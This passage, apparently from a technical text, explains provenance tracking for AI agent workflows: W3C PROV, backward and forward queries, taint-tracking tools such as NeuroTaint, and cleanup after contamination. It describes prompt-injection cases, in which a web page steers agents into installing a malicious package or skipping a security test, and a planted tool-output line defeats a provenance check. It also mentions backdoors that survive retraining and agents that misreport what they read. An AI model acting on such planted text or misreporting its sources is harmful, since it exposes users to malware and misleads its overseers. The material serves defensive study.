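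The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes PROV, a general format for provenance records. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a web page. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so both the coding agent and the developer it works for count as agents.

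If the attacker edits the page after the research agent reads it, the old and new versions are separate entities. A record with only the web address can't show which version the agent read, so the software should also save a copy or a hash of that version.

PROV predates language models, and *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it with types for prompts, responses, model calls and tool calls. The paper's example is a workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which an AI agent helps control a metal 3D printer. The agent bases its decision for each layer partly on its previous decisions, so one error can affect the rest of the printed part. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the researchers demonstrated their queries on a workflow that imitates the real one.

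Their model has no separate type for memory writes, though software could record a write as a tool call. Shah and Kathrotia say such a record needs the identifiers, hashes and labels of the source passages, the writer's identity, and the result of any check. When memory consolidation replaces or revokes older notes, the record should identify those too.

The table shows the running example in this form, plus a support agent that uses the same note to write a help article.

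| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | developer's question, web page | finding | research agent |
| Summarizing | finding | sentence | summarizer |
| Memory write | sentence | note | memory software |
| Coding | task, note, package files | code change | coding agent |
| Release | code change | product release | release pipeline |
| Support writing | customer's question, note | help article | support agent |

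### Backward and forward queries

A backward query identifies what went into a result. Starting from the product release, it finds the activity that generated the release, then what that activity used, and repeats these steps until it reaches the original sources. Here it returns the code change, the task, the package files, the note, the sentence, the finding, the developer's question and the web page.

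A forward query finds what else used a source. A query from the web page returns the finding, the sentence, the note, the code change, the release and the help article. Someone who investigated only the release would have missed the article. A query from the package files returns only the code change and the release. The company therefore has to replace the release, which contains malware, but only has to correct the article.

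The activities in a workflow may happen weeks apart and have separate logs, so tracing contamination forward from one run to later ones requires joining their records. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a provenance graph from an agent's raw log and joins the graphs from several runs.

A forward query can also return items that the source never influenced. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used that paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, if the coding agent read the note and renamed a folder in the same run, the query would return the renamed folder even if the note had no influence on the renaming.

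A log alone can't show which of these items the source influenced. Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own account the weakest evidence of influence, because a model may act on a memory it never mentions or cite a passage it did not use.

### How NeuroTaint reconstructs influence

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, an auditing tool, to infer these influences after a run. It builds a graph in which each point is a tool call, with its arguments, taint labels and session, and each link has a taint label and a confidence score. When an agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with the text and restores them when an agent retrieves the text.

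It looks for three kinds of flow:

| Flow | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit content | the package name from the page appears in an installation command |
| Implicit control | the page persuades the agent to skip a security test, but none of its text appears in the agent's next call |
| Reuse across sessions | the recommendation stays in memory for weeks before the coding agent retrieves it |

At each sink, NeuroTaint first checks for explicit content from the source. It looks for a unique code that it attached to the source, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning in all or part of the source. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source. Rerunning the agent might give a different result. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so it could miss the influence of two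 separate pages that contain the same recommendation.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios that they built. They designed half of the scenarios so that untrusted data would influence a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modeled on FIDES, which mainly checks whether a path runs from an untrusted source to a sink.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
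|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flows found, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would get 0.667, well above the baseline's score. The baseline flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one, so it was hardly better than guessing. It raised no alarms on four of the 20 agent frameworks. The large gap is therefore partly due to the baseline's weakness, and it doesn't show how well FIDES does its intended job of blocking dangerous calls.

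The benchmark also concentrates on the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find. On two outside benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows, the two methods were almost equal. They scored 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of one, and both scored 0.760 on a subset of the other.

TaintBench labels each scenario by what it was meant to do, even if the agent resisted the attack. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the tasks instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink. If so, some of the apparent misses were not detection failures.

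Real flows are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in the benchmark. If one run in a hundred contained a harmful flow and NeuroTaint's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in ten would be genuine. Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses on TaintBench involved text that models had reworded over several steps, as happened to the recommendation before it became a note.

### Connecting agent logs to the operating system

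An agent's log may show that the agent ran a script but not what the script did. In *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, Wei, Shen and colleagues describe MAScope, which combines agent logs with events recorded by the operating system. It matches them by timestamps and shared identifiers such as process numbers and file paths.

In a case study by Wei and colleagues, one agent downloads a configuration document and another uses it to update a script. When a third agent runs the script, the script reads a private login key and sends it to an outside server. The operating system's events reveal the theft, and the agents' logs connect the theft to the document. Wei and colleagues present only this case and give no detection rates.

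Matching can also attribute actions to the wrong agent. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tested a program that links an agent's command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. This avoids guessing between candidates, but if the program misses the real process and detects one similar process, it links the command to that one.

Their program checks for processes at intervals, so it can miss short ones. It detected processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it checked every 500 milliseconds. Monitoring also made the test workloads take a median of 62% to 409% longer. A monitor that receives every event from the operating system should miss fewer short processes. Neither approach can detect what a remote tool does on someone else's server.

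### What cleanup can and can't undo

Agents may keep using contaminated material while people investigate, so the company should first block further use of everything the forward query returned. The repair then depends on what the fault reached.

| Contaminated item | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Package | withdraw it and rebuild the products that contain it | the effects of code that already ran |
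| Credential | revoke and replace it | data that a thief already copied |
| Memory | delete the note and whatever derives from it | actions that agents already took |
| Report | correct or retract it and notify readers | decisions based on the old version |
| Model | retrain it without the bad data | earlier outputs, and models trained on them |

Withdrawing a package from a registry stops new downloads but doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. By the time PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions, many users had already downloaded them. Anyone who ran them had to treat the credentials on their machine as stolen, even after deleting the package.

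Skills have the same problem, because an installed copy stays on the user's machine after the registry removes the skill. The registry could remove the malicious skills that Zenity Labs found, but everyone who had installed one would still have to delete their copy.

Replacing credentials works only if it is complete. The Trivy team missed some of its credentials and Cline deleted the wrong token, and in both cases someone later published an unauthorized release. A company should list every credential that a compromised step could read, including those not known to be stolen. It must remove the attacker's access before replacing them, or the attacker can read the new ones. It should then test each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.

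Deleting the coding agent's note would leave the sentence it came from, any other notes that an agent wrote from that sentence, and the help article. If a note combines the blog's claim with the company's own records, the memory system can rebuild the note from the records alone. Wang and colleagues' graph can also mark an item as invalid without deleting it. The company could use this mark to stop an agent from storing the claim again if it finds the same page later.

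Text can still affect an agent after the software has removed it from the context, because the server that runs the model saves time by keeping intermediate calculations from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which calculations left over from an abandoned series of steps changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the calculations from the cleaned context fixed every case.

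A correction to a report works only if readers see it. Hsiao and Schneider, in *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a study after its retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction. Some authors may have finished writing before the retraction appeared, and a retracted paper isn't necessarily wrong in every respect. But an agent that summarizes the citing papers could repeat a retracted claim without seeing a warning or opening the original.

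Models are the hardest to repair, because nobody can find a training document in the weights and delete it. Further training may not remove the contamination, since the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the bad data, starting from a version saved before it was trained on that data. The developer then has to do the same for every model descended from the contaminated one. If nobody recorded which models those are, testing may identify some of them.

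Payments and emails can't be reliably undone. The company can ask for its money back or send a correction, but the recipient doesn't have to cooperate. It is better to hold such actions briefly so that a check can still cancel them.

### Who writes the record, and what it costs

An attacker who can write to the provenance record can hide the contamination or blame it on something else. Shah and Kathrotia have the software around the model write each record to a store that the agent can't change, because the model may misreport what it read. They cite a test in which one planted line in a tool's output made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to a call that the software had made solved the problem.

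Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so editing an old record breaks the chain. This protects the log from the agent but not from an administrator who can rewrite all of it. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evident or signed logs in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared.

Text records take little space. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the average record was 524 bytes, and writing one usually took less than a tenth of a millisecond. At that size, a run with a thousand records produces about half a megabyte, though a company with a million such runs a day would collect about half a terabyte daily. Screenshots can increase the total for one long run to gigabytes.

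In 120 runs with planted faults, diagnosis using the records identified the step that caused the fault 98.3% of the time. That rate fell to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, and to 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their records were designed to catch, so other faults may be harder to locate.

Privacy is harder to manage than the volume of records, because the records can contain customers' invoices, employees' messages and passwords. A company can store a hash made with a secret key instead of the text, which lets software compare items without exposing them, but an investigator sometimes needs to read the original. Shah and Kathrotia would keep any conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists. If a customer asks the company to delete the conversation sooner, it may have to delete the memory too or lose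 the ability to trace it.

### How far a recall should reach

Recalling every descendant of a bad source can do more harm than the contamination itself. If every item contributes to three later ones, the source has 363 descendants after five levels. If each use passes the fault on half the time, only about 20 descendants are contaminated on average, and a full recall would withdraw more than 300 sound items.

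A recall based on incomplete records can also miss contaminated items. Five activities separate the web page from the product release. If each had a 95% chance of recording its inputs, a forward query from the page would reach the release only 77% of the time.

The company can prioritize the work by how much harm each item could do. The release comes first because customers are running it. The note comes before the help article because agents may still be using the note to make new items, and a renamed folder can wait.

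The company can keep some descendants after checking them again. It can rerun the coding task without the note or the package, then review and keep the parts of the original change that the new run also produces. It can check the help article against its own tests and correct only the sentences that fail.
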